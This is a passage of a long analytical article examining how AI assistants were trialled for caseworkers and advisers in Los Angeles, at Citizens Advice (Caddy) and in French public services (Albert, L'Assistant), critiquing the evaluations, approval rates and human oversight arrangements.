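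Models also make fewer mistakes on easy questions. Of the 89 questions in the experiment, 31 were easy and 30 were hard. The researchers used a wrong suggestion for four of the easy questions and 20 of the hard ones. These numbers aren't error rates, because the researchers left out some wrong suggestions to keep the tests balanced, but the gap is wide. A real tool would therefore be wrong mostly on questions that the caseworker couldn't have answered anyway.

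Staff told to use the chatbot only for hard questions would have to know which ones those are. The auditors rated the questions' difficulty in advance, but their ratings matched the caseworkers' results for only about half. Six questions that the auditors thought easy turned out to be hard for caseworkers.

### Right answers that nobody used

Caseworkers were less accurate than the chatbot's suggestions, and the gap widened as the suggestions improved. It was 6 percentage points with low-accuracy suggestions, about 14 with medium and 22 with high. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65% correctly. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and consider it a bigger problem than the harm from wrong suggestions.

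They attribute it to a lack of trust, and the participants' estimates fit that explanation. On average, participants thought 76% of the suggestions they saw were correct, when the true average was 86%. But the experiment didn't vary trust, so this is only a plausible explanation.

"Plateau" may also be the wrong word, because a straight line fits the results about as well. A plateau would mean that caseworkers stop improving once the chatbot passes a certain accuracy, and scores did rise by only 3 points between the medium and high groups. But with 17 people in the medium group, it is hard to tell a plateau from a steady rise. In the study's regression, each additional point of chatbot accuracy adds 0.57 points to the caseworker's accuracy. At that rate, caseworkers fall further behind the chatbot as it improves, even if they treat a perfect tool exactly as they treat a mediocre one.

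If improvement really stopped at about 80%, an agency would gain nothing by paying for a better tool, but if the straight line is right, it would gain roughly half of every improvement in the tool.

A simple calculation supports the researchers' claim that unused right answers matter more than wrong suggestions. If a tool is right on 85 of 100 questions, the experiment's averages imply that caseworkers would correctly answer about 67 of those 85, and about 3 of the 15 the tool got wrong. That makes 70 correct answers, compared with 49 for the control group. Without the tool, caseworkers would have got about 6 of those 15 right, so wrong suggestions lost them about 3 correct answers. Right suggestions gained them about 24, and would have gained them another 18 if they had followed every one.

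So in every hundred answers, the caseworkers' own judgement fixed 3 of the chatbot's errors and introduced 18 new ones. If they had accepted every suggestion, they would have got 85 right. An agency that cared only about average accuracy should tell them to do that, but then all 15 wrong suggestions would reach clients, and the caseworker who is supposed to be responsible for the advice would have had no part in it. Like the benchmark scores, this count gives all errors equal weight.

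Most of the obvious remedies affect right and wrong suggestions alike. Gosciak and colleagues propose telling staff how accurate the chatbot is overall, which might make them follow it more often but would not help them find the wrong suggestions. They also discuss warning staff about the tool's limits, but note that earlier studies of warnings found little benefit and some risk that people would lose trust in accurate suggestions too. A confidence score for each suggestion is more promising in principle because it could separate right suggestions from wrong ones. However, the score must be well calibrated, and it may not help when the person and the model tend to be wrong about the same things.

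### What the experiment left out

The suggestions in the experiment had no citations, whereas Nava's chatbot shows quotations and links so that caseworkers can check its answers. The researchers also asked participants not to use Google, chatbots or other outside tools. The 18.5% therefore measures how often caseworkers recognize a wrong answer from memory, not how often they would find the error if they looked it up.

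Gosciak and colleagues are studying whether citations improve caseworkers' accuracy, but they do not appear to have published any results yet. Their survey of the participants gives some reason to doubt that caseworkers would look up the original rule. About 43% said they consult policy manuals once a month or less, or never, while 45% said they use Google more than once a day. A quotation beside the answer is much easier to read than a manual, so caseworkers may use it more.

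The ban on outside tools also affects the measured benefit. A caseworker without a chatbot would normally search the web, phone someone or ask a colleague, and would probably get more than 49% of these questions right. The 21-point average gain is measured against a caseworker with no help at all, so the gain over her usual methods could be a good deal smaller.

Participants may not have been paying full attention, either. Halfway through, a question told them to select an answer they would otherwise be unlikely to choose, and 37% didn't. The researchers kept these people in the main results, arguing that caseworkers in real offices are distracted too. Excluding them changes little, so carelessness, at least the kind this check detects, doesn't explain the results. The 79 who passed the check did almost as badly after a wrong suggestion (20.6% correct) and used right suggestions no better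 (73.2%). On easy questions, wrong suggestions hurt them even more, lowering their accuracy from 79% to 24%.

The average caseworker's median time per question was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 seconds without. Caseworkers with suggestions had more to read in about the same time, so they presumably spent less of it working out the answer themselves. The researchers took the similar times as a sign that suggestions neither increase nor reduce a caseworker's workload. In an office, caseworkers would also have to type the question, perhaps more than once, and open the source if they wanted to check the answer.

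The experiment also favored the chatbot because experts had picked the best correct suggestion for each question, and participants only had to match it to one of the options. But the experts had also picked the most plausible wrong suggestions, and a real tool's errors may sometimes be easier to spot. Because these choices affect the results in different directions, the size of each effect could be quite different in practice. I am more confident in the finding that people without a source to consult follow wrong suggestions on questions they could have answered.

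### The "40%" in Nava's report

Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an estimated 40% on average. Digital Government Hub, an online library for people who work on government technology, repeats the figure in its entry *Helping the Helpers*. Neither source explains that this is a relative increase, so a reader could easily take it to mean 40 percentage points.

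The accuracy results come from the randomized experiment, in which suggestions raised average accuracy from 49% to 70%. That is a gain of 21 points, or 44% of the starting figure. The reported 40% is presumably this relative gain, rounded or calculated slightly differently.

It is also a stretch to attribute the gain to the chatbot, because the participants saw prepared suggestions. More than half of those who saw any suggestions saw a version that was at least 96% accurate, while Nava's own tool scored 85% on the same questions. The medium-accuracy group, whose suggestions averaged 87%, gained 24 points, so the headline figure isn't necessarily too high for a tool of that quality under the experiment's conditions. But nobody measured the gain with the real tool and real clients. Chen and colleagues add that such tools help newer staff in particular, but the experiment gives this little support,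 because years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy.

### Fourteen weeks in six organisations

The pilot put the working chatbot inside the Benefit Navigator, a web tool that caseworkers use to find benefits and tax credits for their clients. Nava PBC announced the pilot with Imagine LA, a Los Angeles charity that managed the Benefit Navigator at the time. The evaluation names another non-profit, Amplifi, as the tool's provider.

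In the field pilot, Chen and colleagues followed 61 caseworkers in six organisations. They compared a group that had the chatbot with one that didn't, using usage logs, surveys and interviews. Unlike in the experiment, the groups were not randomly assigned, so differences between them could have causes other than the chatbot. The pilot mainly tested whether caseworkers would use the chatbot and whether it made their work easier.

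About 65% of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot, and those who did sent an average of 14 prompts each over 14 weeks, or one a week. Use declined over that period.

This low use may partly reflect how seldom caseworkers need such a tool. In the survey that accompanied the experiment, 52% of participants said that a question they can't answer comes up a couple of times a month or less. A third of those participants had also taken part in Nava's pilot. If caseworkers use the chatbot only when they are stuck, we would expect about one prompt a week.

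Infrequent use makes it harder to learn where a tool goes wrong. A caseworker who sent 14 prompts to a chatbot with 76% accuracy would get three or four wrong answers during the whole pilot, and might not recognize any of them. The participants in the experiment saw 45 suggestions in a row and still couldn't judge their quality.

Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025), based on staff interviews and usage data, gives more detail on why caseworkers did or didn't use the chatbot. Some ran benefit checks only once or twice a month and forgot it existed. Others found it quicker to give out a phone number they already knew, or preferred each programme's official website. The chatbot covered state and federal programmes but couldn't list local shelters or hotlines, which clients in a crisis often need first.

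Some caseworkers worried about passing on outdated rules and wanted a "last updated" date on every answer. That is reasonable, but a recent date would falsely reassure them if the answer came from a page like the CalFresh Guide's, which lists an old mileage rate.

Those who did use the chatbot liked that it was fast and showed its sources. Some used it to learn about unfamiliar topics, where the experiment found the largest gains. One caseworker read up on tax credits for foster youth before holding advice sessions. Others used it to double-check steps and documents they already had in mind before making a recommendation. Double-checking exposes them to a risk that the experiment found on easy questions, where a wrong suggestion can replace a correct answer. The experiment didn't test what happens when caseworkers settle on an answer before asking the chatbot. They could be harder to sway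 than those who see the question and the suggestion together, so the risk may be smaller in practice.

Satisfaction was mixed. Chen and colleagues report a Net Promoter Score of 11. This score is based on how likely people say they are, from 0 to 10, to recommend something. It is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. Here 40% answered 9 or 10, so about 29% must have answered 6 or below. Nava PBC gives the median answer as 8 and calls this high overall satisfaction, which is generous given how many respondents gave low scores.

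The evaluation didn't establish whether the chatbot made the work easier. Caseworkers' survey responses suggested that it reduced some of the stress and the effort of learning the rules, but the differences were not statistically significant. The sample was small, and too few people completed the final survey. The chatbot's answers were written at the level of the last three years of American high school. Experts recommend a level about two years lower, although the policy manuals are harder still and require college-level reading. A caseworker therefore usually has to reword an answer before she gives it to a client, and often has to translate it, since most caseworkers in the experiment also served clients in Spanish. In doing so, she may notice an error, but she may also leave out a condition that the answer included.

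A few "super users" relied on the chatbot far more than everyone else. They worked at sites where staff took an active part in the training, managers kept reminding people about the tool and colleagues helped one another with it. Sites that take in new clients quickly also used the chatbot more than those that support the same clients over a long period, probably because new clients bring new questions. With only six organisations, the evaluation can't separate the effect of good management from the effect of having more questions to ask. The heavy use it measured at some sites is a good sign only if staff can tell when the chatbot is wrong.

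## Caddy at Citizens Advice: answers approved by a supervisor

Citizens Advice is a network of local charities in England and Wales that gives free advice on benefits, debt, housing and other problems. Its assistant, Caddy, drafts answers to advisers' questions. In Los Angeles, only the caseworker who asked the question checked the chatbot's answer, but in the version of Caddy that the charity tested, a supervisor also had to approve each draft before the adviser could see it.

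### Trainees waiting for supervisors

Before Caddy, a trainee adviser with a difficult case would message a supervisor, who identified the legal issues and suggested what to do. Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the strain on this arrangement, based on a March 2025 talk by Stuart Pearson of the Citizens Advice group for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford. The rising cost of living brought in more clients with more complicated problems, and there were too few experienced supervisors to answer all the trainees' questions, so trainees and their clients had to wait.

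Other advice charities are short of people too. *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026), from AdviceUK, a membership body for advice organisations, reports that 51% of members who responded to a survey had turned clients away in the past year because they lacked capacity. AdviceUK's *Building a National Advice Workforce Strategy* (2026) adds that experienced advisers, presumably the people best able to supervise trainees, are leaving for better-paid work.

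Pearson's group built a first prototype in about four weeks. The sturdier version took about another year because people worked on it roughly two days a week without direct funding, as Pearson explained in *Building Caddy*, a set of answers published by the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations (SCVO). The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a British government unit that builds AI tools for public services, helped make Caddy usable by other organisations.

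### One question from start to finish

Suppose a client with a pension of £33,000 asks whether he must repay his winter fuel payment, the question that GOV.UK Chat answered with a misleading "no". The trainee types the question into the chat program her office already uses. Caddy identifies the topic and searches GOV.UK and AdviserNet, the charity's reference material for advisers. A language model then drafts an answer with links. According to SCVO, the model was Anthropic's Claude in March 2025.

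The draft goes to a supervisor, who can approve or reject it and add comments. If she approves it, the trainee receives the draft with any extra context. If she rejects it, the trainee sees only her comments, according to the product documentation, *Introducing Caddy*. Some descriptions mention the supervisor "editing" the draft, but she seems to write notes beside it rather than change the text.

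In the pensioner's case, a good supervisor might approve the draft and remind the trainee to ask about savings and rent, which count towards the income limit. The trainee then asks, and explains the answer in her own words, but the supervisor doesn't check that conversation. If the trainee forgets to ask about the rent, the pensioner may leave with the wrong answer even though the supervisor approved a correct one.

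An experienced supervisor may notice an outdated rule or a missing exception that a trainee would overlook. She is less able to notice a missing fact about the client, because she hasn't spoken to him and depends on what the trainee typed.

Caddy also changes the supervisor's job from working out an answer to judging one already drafted. This is faster, but a fluent draft may steer her towards an answer she wouldn't have given on her own. In the Los Angeles experiment, wrong suggestions misled caseworkers even on questions they could usually answer. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment with supervisors, who know more but also have a queue to get through.

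Another risk is that the trainee skips the links because a supervisor has approved the answer, while the supervisor assumes the trainee will read them. An office can avoid this by deciding who opens the links.

Pearson defended the supervisor's role when someone asked whether the money would be better spent on training. He told SCVO that the role was a crucial safeguard against the model's errors, although the team planned to automate answers that were consistently correct. Approval also has a legal purpose in immigration advice, which only accredited organisations may give. Pearson argues that Caddy doesn't itself give advice, because a supervisor covered by the organisation's accreditation validates each response. An office that dropped this step for immigration questions could no longer rely on that argument.

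### A trial with few published details

i.AI describes the test as a randomised controlled trial. Its product page, *Caddy*, gives four results:

- 80% of drafts were good enough to go to advisers without revision.
- Caddy generated an answer, and a supervisor validated and returned it, in about four minutes.
- Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in the advice they gave.
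- They were 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's issue.

For the last result, advisers themselves reported whether they could resolve the issue, which the product page doesn't mention. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*, which quotes from a blog post by Andreas Varotsis, then i.AI's head of AI capability, makes this clear. It also reports that the results came from more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy. The trial was apparently part of the pilot that Stanford Justice Innovation describes, which lasted four to six weeks in six local offices.

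These accounts leave out much of what a reader would need to judge the trial, including the number of advisers, what the control group used instead of Caddy, how precise the estimates are, and whether i.AI randomised advisers, calls or whole offices.

The unit of randomisation matters because advisers in the same office share supervisors. If Caddy saved supervisors time, they could answer the control group faster too, and the trial would understate Caddy's benefit. The trial would overstate it if Caddy's drafts filled up the queue and made the control group wait longer. People in the control group may also get hold of the tool. In *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025), i.AI's evaluation lead describes people in control groups borrowing colleagues' laptops to use the tool under test, but doesn't name the trial.

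Like the 40% in Nava's report, the figures for confidence and resolved issues are relative, and the accounts omit the underlying percentages. "Twice as likely" could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%.

i.AI does not appear to have published a full evaluation report. Its June 2025 article on evaluation links to a complete report for another of its tools, Consult, but promises only "some details" of the evaluation for Caddy. A longer report may exist inside i.AI or Citizens Advice. For now, outsiders have a handful of headline results and no way to check how i.AI reached them.

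### Ten minutes, eight minutes and four

The most widely repeated result is that Caddy halves the time taken, but accounts differ on which time they mean. The Sky News report *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (Baker, 2025) gives a figure for phone calls. *Building better frontline services*, i.AI's web page about its current tools, refers to the time taken to respond to questions.

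| Account | What became faster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Caddy* | An answer drafted, checked and returned | Not given | About 4 minutes |
| Stanford Justice Innovation | The response to an adviser | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Baker | The average phone call | 8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| *Building better frontline services* | The response to a question | Not given | Half the time |

Stanford Justice Innovation describes its figures as a 50% fall, but a drop from ten minutes to four is 60%. Baker's figures do show a 50% fall. But if a checked answer takes about four minutes to arrive, the average call can hardly last only four minutes, since the adviser also has to hear the problem and explain the answer. The average may include many calls in which the adviser didn't use Caddy, or someone may have mistaken the response time for the length of the call.

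The difference matters because ministers have drawn conclusions from it. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told Baker that HMRC has 100,000 conversations a day and asked people to imagine halving the time they take. Halving the wait for a supervisor's answer would halve only the part of a call that the adviser spends waiting.

The published results do not measure how much time supervisors spend, although relieving them was one of Caddy's main purposes. Reviewing an answer is probably quicker than writing one. But advisers used to look up some answers in the charity's documentation, and if they now ask Caddy instead, supervisors have to review those answers too. The extra reviews could take up all the time saved.

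### What an 80% approval rate can hide

The 80% in the trial is the share of drafts that supervisors passed without changes. Stanford Justice Innovation takes it to be the share that were correct, which could be higher or lower. A supervisor may send back an accurate draft because it is incomplete, or approve a wrong one because she missed the error.

The following invented cases show how much the drafts could differ with the same approval rate. In each case, supervisors approve 80 of 100 drafts without revision.

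| | Correct drafts | Correct and passed | Wrong and passed | Wrong and stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checking | 80 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Good drafts, fussy supervisors | 90 | 78 | 2 | 8 |
| Weaker drafts, hurried supervisors | 70 | 68 | 12 | 18 |

In the third case, 15% of the answers that advisers receive are wrong, even though a supervisor approved each one. The published 80% figure is consistent with this case. To tell the cases apart, specialists would have to check a sample of approved drafts without knowing the supervisor's decision.

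i.AI's own standard for quality is how accurate a tool's output is compared with that of a person doing the same task, according to *i.AI's approach to evaluation*. It has published no such comparison for Caddy. A useful one would have specialists mark Caddy's approved answers alongside answers that supervisors wrote in the old way. The supervisors' own answers must have contained some errors, so Caddy could make mistakes and still be an improvement.

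i.AI now reports a 90% approval rating for Caddy, but this comes from advisers, whereas the earlier 80% came from supervisors' decisions on individual drafts. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the drafts have become more accurate. The Los Angeles caseworkers could barely judge how accurate their chatbot was, so advisers' approval is better evidence that they like Caddy than that its answers are correct.

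The result on confidence has a similar limit, because an adviser would feel just as confident about a wrong answer that her supervisor had approved. A checked answer does give her good reason to feel more confident, and a hesitant adviser may leave a client unsure what to do. An adviser's report that she resolved an issue also doesn't show that the advice was right. An adviser who wrongly told a client not to claim would probably record the issue as resolved. Citizens Advice would need to follow up with clients or check the advice against their circumstances to find such cases.

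The government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* tells evaluators to be clear about risks and possible unintended consequences. For Caddy, the obvious risk is that a supervisor approves a wrong answer and it reaches a client. The published results do not include a count of such cases.

The pilot team traced some of the problems in drafts that supervisors did not pass to vague or incomplete questions, and others to gaps in the two approved sources, especially on specialised welfare and debt cases. It considered adding more sources and letting Caddy ask follow-up questions. On the SNAP benchmark, letting models ask for missing facts raised scores far more than giving them a web search did, so follow-up questions may well improve Caddy more than extra sources would.

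### Letting advisers approve their own answers

Some advisers in the pilot asked to approve Caddy's answers themselves in low-risk cases. In response, the team began to explore self-approval for experienced advisers.

One argument for letting advisers approve some drafts themselves is that it would shorten the queue for supervisors. If advisers could approve half of the drafts, supervisors could spend twice as long on each of the others and would be more likely to open the source and find any errors. Experienced advisers also look up rules and advise clients without asking anyone, so it would be odd to require approval for an answer from Caddy when an adviser could read the same GOV.UK page and act on it alone.

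A trial at the Department for Education gives this some support. *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026), by the digital agency dxw, describes three months of work with a central team that answers policy questions from regional officers. The team's experts tried an assistant on old questions and then used it on new ones for a fortnight. It was useful when an expert understood the local situation and needed the relevant national guidance. dxw started from three principles learned from the Stockport group. One was to keep a human in the loop, and dxw concluded that this principle was evolving.

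But the experts in that trial were more like Caddy's supervisors than its trainees. dxw also lists the ability to recognise inaccurate answers as a condition for using such a tool. An adviser usually asks Caddy a question because she doesn't know the answer, so she may be the wrong person to approve Caddy's response.

Deciding which cases are low-risk is also hard. The Los Angeles results suggest that neither an easy question nor an experienced adviser guarantees safety. Citizens Advice could instead require advisers to pass a test on a topic before they approve answers about it.

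Citizens Advice could test self-approval while still giving clients only answers that a supervisor has approved. For a few weeks, experienced advisers would see each draft immediately and record whether they would approve it, but wait for the supervisor's decision before advising the client. Specialists would then check all the drafts on which adviser and supervisor disagreed, and a sample of those on which they agreed. If advisers caught nearly all the errors on a topic, the charity could let them approve answers on that topic only. It could choose the first topics partly by how often supervisors had rejected drafts on them, but a low rejection rate is reassuring only if supervisors were reading the drafts, which would need to be tested separately.

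### A bank of vetted answers

The team's other plan is to build a bank of answers that advisers could use without a supervisor's review. Stanford Justice Innovation describes the aim as "100% accurate" answers, which might later support a chatbot for clients with basic legal questions.

One careful review could serve hundreds of clients. A specialist could check an answer against the law with no client waiting, and people who asked the same question in different towns would get the same reply. A review like this is likely to be a better check than hundreds of quick approvals of slightly different drafts.

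The bank would also spread any mistake that survived the review, because a wrong entry reaches everyone whose question retrieves it, not just one client as a wrong draft does. Approval in the live service is therefore not enough to admit an answer to the bank, since the supervisor approved the draft for one client and may have added a comment that changed its meaning. Each entry would need a fresh review, a list of the sources it depends on, and a rule that withdraws it when one of them changes.

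An accurate entry can still be wrong for a particular client. "You do not have to repay your winter fuel payment" may be right for one pensioner with £33,000 a year and wrong for another who also receives rent. Caddy would have to check whether a new question matches the stored one, and would again risk retrieving a passage that fits the topic but not the client. The safest entries would be facts that are the same for everyone, such as a deadline or a phone number. Answers that state their conditions and list the questions an adviser should ask would be the next safest.

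A chatbot for clients would remove the adviser as well as the supervisor. It would also conflict with Citizens Advice's first principle for Caddy, that clients must always speak to a human. The Stockport group has already built Sparky, a chatbot that answers general energy questions from the public at any hour and passes complex queries from vulnerable users to an adviser. Citizens Advice's *Conference Awards Shortlist 2025* (2025) mentions work with the national charity on how Sparky could contribute to a "client facing Caddy". The client-facing version was a plan, and the shortlist entry gives no accuracy figures for Sparky.

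Demand for such a tool probably exists. In the poll that AdviceUK commissioned, 35% of British adults had already used an AI tool for advice or information on a problem such as money, benefits or housing, and a chatbot limited to Citizens Advice's own material might well serve them better than a general one. But 81% agreed that AI can't replace a human adviser for complex or sensitive problems. Eastern Eye's *What happens when your bank or energy company puts an AI chatbot* reports that Citizens Advice itself has called on banks, energy companies and other essential services to guarantee a right to talk to a human. The charity could offer its own chatbot without contradicting itself as long as clients can easily reach an adviser, but a client with a plausible wrong answer has no reason to ask for one.

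### The public panel

Clients have little say in how an advice charity sets up its software, so the Caddy team took the project to a panel of residents, the Greater Manchester People's Panel for AI. Manchester Metropolitan University had created the panel particularly for communities that rarely take part in discussions about technology. According to its *Research summary*, the university recruited nine people at events in Salford and Stockport from July 2022 and gave them two days' training on data, AI and ethics. Under the panel's terms of reference (Manchester Metropolitan University, 2023), at least five or six trained panellists question one or two presenters at each session, with two independent facilitators.

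The panel gave feedback on Caddy's risks, ethics and features. Stanford Justice Innovation doesn't report what the panellists recommended or whether the team changed anything as a result. People with two days' training can't be expected to find errors in benefits advice, but they can judge whether clients should know that a machine drafted an answer. Kyle seemed to see it as an advantage that callers wouldn't know. Citizens Advice's principles require that advisers know when they are using AI-generated information, but the published list includes no similar promise to clients.

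In Bovens's terms, the panel is a weak forum. It can ask questions and give an opinion, but Citizens Advice faces no formal consequences if it ignores that opinion.

### From two offices to more than 40

Caddy began in two centres in Greater Manchester, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI and Citizens Advice develop AI assistant*, and then spread to the pilot's six offices. In March 2025, Citizens Advice planned to roll it out nationally later that year, but the rollout has taken longer. In September 2026, *Building better frontline services* reported that over 40 local offices were using Caddy and more than 70 were on a waiting list, with an ambition to reach all 250. The page had the same figures in July, so they may be slightly out of date.

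Lack of funding may be one reason for the delay. Pearson told SCVO that Caddy had received no direct funding and would need a more robust model once it moved beyond the pilot. If approval remains compulsory, each new office will also need enough supervisors to review the drafts.

It is unclear whether a supervisor still reviews every answer. The early documentation and the accounts from March 2025 all describe the review as a fixed step, and i.AI's product page states that advisers and supervisors "always" review and validate the content before anyone presents it. But the 2026 page says that Caddy "routes responses for human checks when needed", which may be loose wording for the same procedure or may mean that some answers now go straight to advisers. Neither i.AI nor Citizens Advice appears to have published a rule that settles this.

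If the newer wording is literal, it matters who decides when a check is needed. An office could require one for every trainee or for particular topics, and later find out whether staff had followed the rule. If advisers request a check only when they have doubts, wrong answers that convince them will go unchecked. The trial's results would also be a poor guide to a service where only some answers are checked, because i.AI obtained them with supervisors reviewing the drafts, and about one draft in five did not pass unchanged.

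## French public-service counters: Albert and the drafting of replies to users

France Services is a network of local counters where generalist advisers help people deal with several administrations, for example over tax, benefits or health insurance. From 2024 the state offered a document-grounded assistant called Albert to advisers who volunteered to use it, but in January 2026 the press reported that the state would not extend the tool. In two other trials, officials elsewhere used AI to draft replies to users' online comments and to do general office work. The government published results for those two trials, but apparently none for the counters.

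### One adviser for many administrations

According to a French Senate report from the 2023–24 session, the France Services network has about 2,600 counters. The report describes the network as an excellent place to use a language model, because no adviser can master every subject.

Albert came from DINUM, the directorate that coordinates the French state's digital projects. In its press release *Intelligence artificielle* (2023), DINUM promised personalised answers and visible sources, from a tool made by and for public officials. According to Génération-NT's article *Albert* (January 2026), an adviser at the counter typed a question, and Albert searched a set of documents considered reliable and drafted an answer that cited its sources. The adviser then decided what to tell the visitor.

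The Sénat report calls this the "co-pilot" model and prefers it to letting the public use the chatbot directly, partly because the chatbot might invent answers. Supervisors had to approve drafts in Caddy's trial, but published accounts of the Albert trial don't mention approval by a second person, so checking the draft fell to the adviser who had asked the question.

The same report lists tasks that officials should not give to generative AI because they have only one right answer, such as assessing whether someone qualifies for a social benefit. Questions about eligibility are presumably among the most common at a counter. General information about a benefit would be acceptable on this view, but it is as hard to separate from an eligibility assessment here as in Los Angeles.

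### Retraining or document search

The original plan for Albert relied on fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on extra examples. According to the Sénat, these were mainly 43,000 question-and-answer sheets from the website of Services Publics+, a programme for improving public services, and 40,000 questions generated from the state's official information sheets. DINUM began with Meta's Llama 2, then switched to Mistral 7B, the smallest model from the French company Mistral AI.

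A fine-tuned model can answer quickly without searching documents, but it gives the adviser no source passage to check and needs retraining whenever a rule changes. The tool that Génération-NT describes did search documents, so DINUM must have added retrieval to the plan or replaced fine-tuning with it. If DINUM combined the two, a draft might state last year's rule, learned in training, beside a link to this year's, and the adviser would catch the error only by opening the link.

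The senators also objected to the choice of model. They argued that DINUM had picked a small, weak one because it was French and open, when larger general models did far better without any retraining. Since the information sheets are public, they thought that putting sovereignty above all else could be counterproductive. They overlooked that an adviser's question about a visitor's benefits may include details of her health or immigration status, which is a good reason to keep the tool on the state's own servers even if every document in it is public. The criticism of the model's quality is harder to answer, and a weak model may well have contributed to what happened next.

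### Why Albert stopped at 48 centres

The trial took place in 48 France Services centres, less than 2% of the network. The government had hoped for a wide rollout in 2025. Génération-NT reported that DINUM instead decided not to extend the tool "in its current form", after unions had complained of recurring technical faults and wrong answers. Boursorama's *Fonction publique* (2026), an AFP report from June, describes the trial as a failure.

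No official evaluation appears to be public, so it is unclear how many advisers took part, how many questions they asked, what share of the answers were wrong, and how often advisers changed or discarded a draft. The government told parliament in June 2025 that DINUM's small trials made it possible to measure accuracy and the quality of replies to users, among other things (Assemblée nationale, written answer, *Développement de l'intelligence artificielle dans la fonction publique*). If DINUM measured these at the counters, it does not appear to have published the results.

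Wrong answers are a plausible reason for stopping Albert, but without an error rate, outsiders can't tell how bad it was. GOV.UK Chat also started with a low score, and its team spent more than two years improving it before giving it to all users of the app. Even a tool that was 90% accurate would have produced plenty of wrong answers for the French unions to report. DINUM may have stopped a product that could never have worked well enough, or an ordinary first version that was given to advisers too early.

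The complaints show that staff noticed some of the errors, but not what share, because staff couldn't complain about errors they missed. The Los Angeles caseworkers caught few wrong suggestions, but they had no sources to open. Advisers using Albert had sources and may have done much better. The missing evaluation is a considerable loss, because France already had the tool in use in offices, with citations on the screen.

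DINUM has defended the spending, saying that developing the counter tool took a "minimal" part of an annual AI budget of €1.2 million, according to KultureGeek's *Albert, l'IA de l'État français, ne sera pas généralisée après des ratés*. It also told the press that most projects under the Albert name are now permanent. That is compatible with failure at the counters, because the name covers several products. Albert API, for example, is a gateway that connects administrations' own software to various language models. DINUM's page *Albert API* describes it as the directorate's installation of OpenGateLLM, open-source software that the French state developed. Another product, Albert Conversation, became the general assistant that the government launched in 2026.

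### Drafting replies to users' comments

Services Publics+ lets people comment online on their experience of a public service, and the administration undertakes to reply. In October 2023 the government gave volunteer officials a chatbot that drafted these replies. It ran on Claude 2, a model from the American company Anthropic. About 1,000 officials took part, and after two months DINUM published these results:

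- In the services that volunteered, AI helped with one reply in two.
- The average time to reply fell from seven days to three.
- 70% of the officials felt positive about using the tool.
- 74% of users were satisfied with the reply they received.

The Sénat report is less enthusiastic about the trial, noting that the government first welcomed the results and then stopped publicising them, apparently because staff had found the tool hard to adopt. The senators also considered the task marginal, since answering online comments is a tiny part of public service. Two years later, however, a report by three government inspectorates, *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026), cited Services Publics+ as an example of AI improving relations with users. It said reply times had fallen from 19 days to three.

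In both accounts the wait for a reply fell to three days, but from seven days in one and 19 in the other. The inspectors may have used a different period or a different group of services, but they don't explain the difference in their summary. Whichever figure is right, the chatbot is unlikely to have caused all of the fall. Drafting a reply to a comment takes minutes, or perhaps an hour if the case is complicated, so most of a seven-day wait must be time when nobody is working on the reply. Faster drafting can shorten that wait if staff have a backlog, but so can a minister's announcement that the government is timing the replies, and the two effects can't be separated without a control group.

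### What satisfaction leaves unmeasured

The 2023 release gives no baseline for the 74% satisfaction rate, such as the rate before the trial or the rate for replies that officials wrote unaided. The inspectors report that satisfaction rose, but their summary doesn't give the figures.

It is also unclear which replies the 74% covers. If it covers all replies from the participating services, and AI helped with half of them, then satisfaction with the AI-assisted half could be anywhere from 48% (if every user who got an unaided reply was satisfied) to 100%. The true figure is probably near the middle of that range, but the published number isn't enough to confirm this.

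Even a precise satisfaction rate would not measure whether the replies were correct. Suppose a woman complains that an office returned her application because a document was missing. Three days later she gets a courteous reply that names the document and apologises, and she rates it highly. If the draft named the wrong document, she will find out weeks later when the office returns her application again, and her rating will still count towards the 74%. Another user who gets an accurate reply that he missed a deadline and has no remedy is likely to be dissatisfied, although the official did everything right. A language model that writes warm, fluent prose could raise satisfaction while leaving accuracy unchanged or lowering it.

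The officials' 70% figure has a similar weakness. The officials had volunteered, and they rated how they felt about the tool, which is as poor a guide to accuracy here as in Los Angeles.

Replies to comments also depend on facts in users' files, but the Sénat report notes that these tools give access only to general information. The official has to look up, for example, why the office returned an application, and add the reason to the draft. A better evaluation would compare a sample of replies with the files and count how many people had to write again about the same problem.

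### A general assistant for a million officials

In June 2026 the government opened a tool called L'Assistant, which runs on Mistral's models, to about one million of the state's 2.6 million officials. The minister's office told AFP that this extension would cost about €700,000. CommentCaMarche's *Pour une IA souveraine, le Gouvernement déploie son ChatGPT français dans l'administration* (2026) compares the tool to ChatGPT and gives summarising files and writing emails as examples of how officials use it.

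L'Assistant is a general assistant, not a document-grounded one. Such a tool works from what its model learned in training and any text the user supplies, and it may search more widely. An official who asks for a summary of a six-page note can check it against the original. But an adviser who asks a general assistant whether a visitor can claim a benefit may have nothing to check the answer against, or only a page that nobody at the agency has vetted.

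| | Services Publics+ tool | Albert at France Services | L'Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Draft replies to online comments | Answer advisers' questions from official documents | Write, summarise, translate, answer questions |
| Trial | About 1,000 volunteers | 48 centres, number of advisers unpublished | 10,000 licences |
| Published measures | Satisfaction and reply time | None found | Opinions, use, a small timed test |
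| What followed | Less publicity, then praise from inspectors in 2026 | Not extended | Opened to about one million officials |

The government evaluated L'Assistant before the launch. The directorate for public transformation (DITP), which also runs Services Publics+, worked with DINUM and academic researchers to survey and interview testers in the economic and justice ministries between December 2025 and June 2026. *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026) reports that about 75% found the assistant useful for their job and 66% thought it saved them time.

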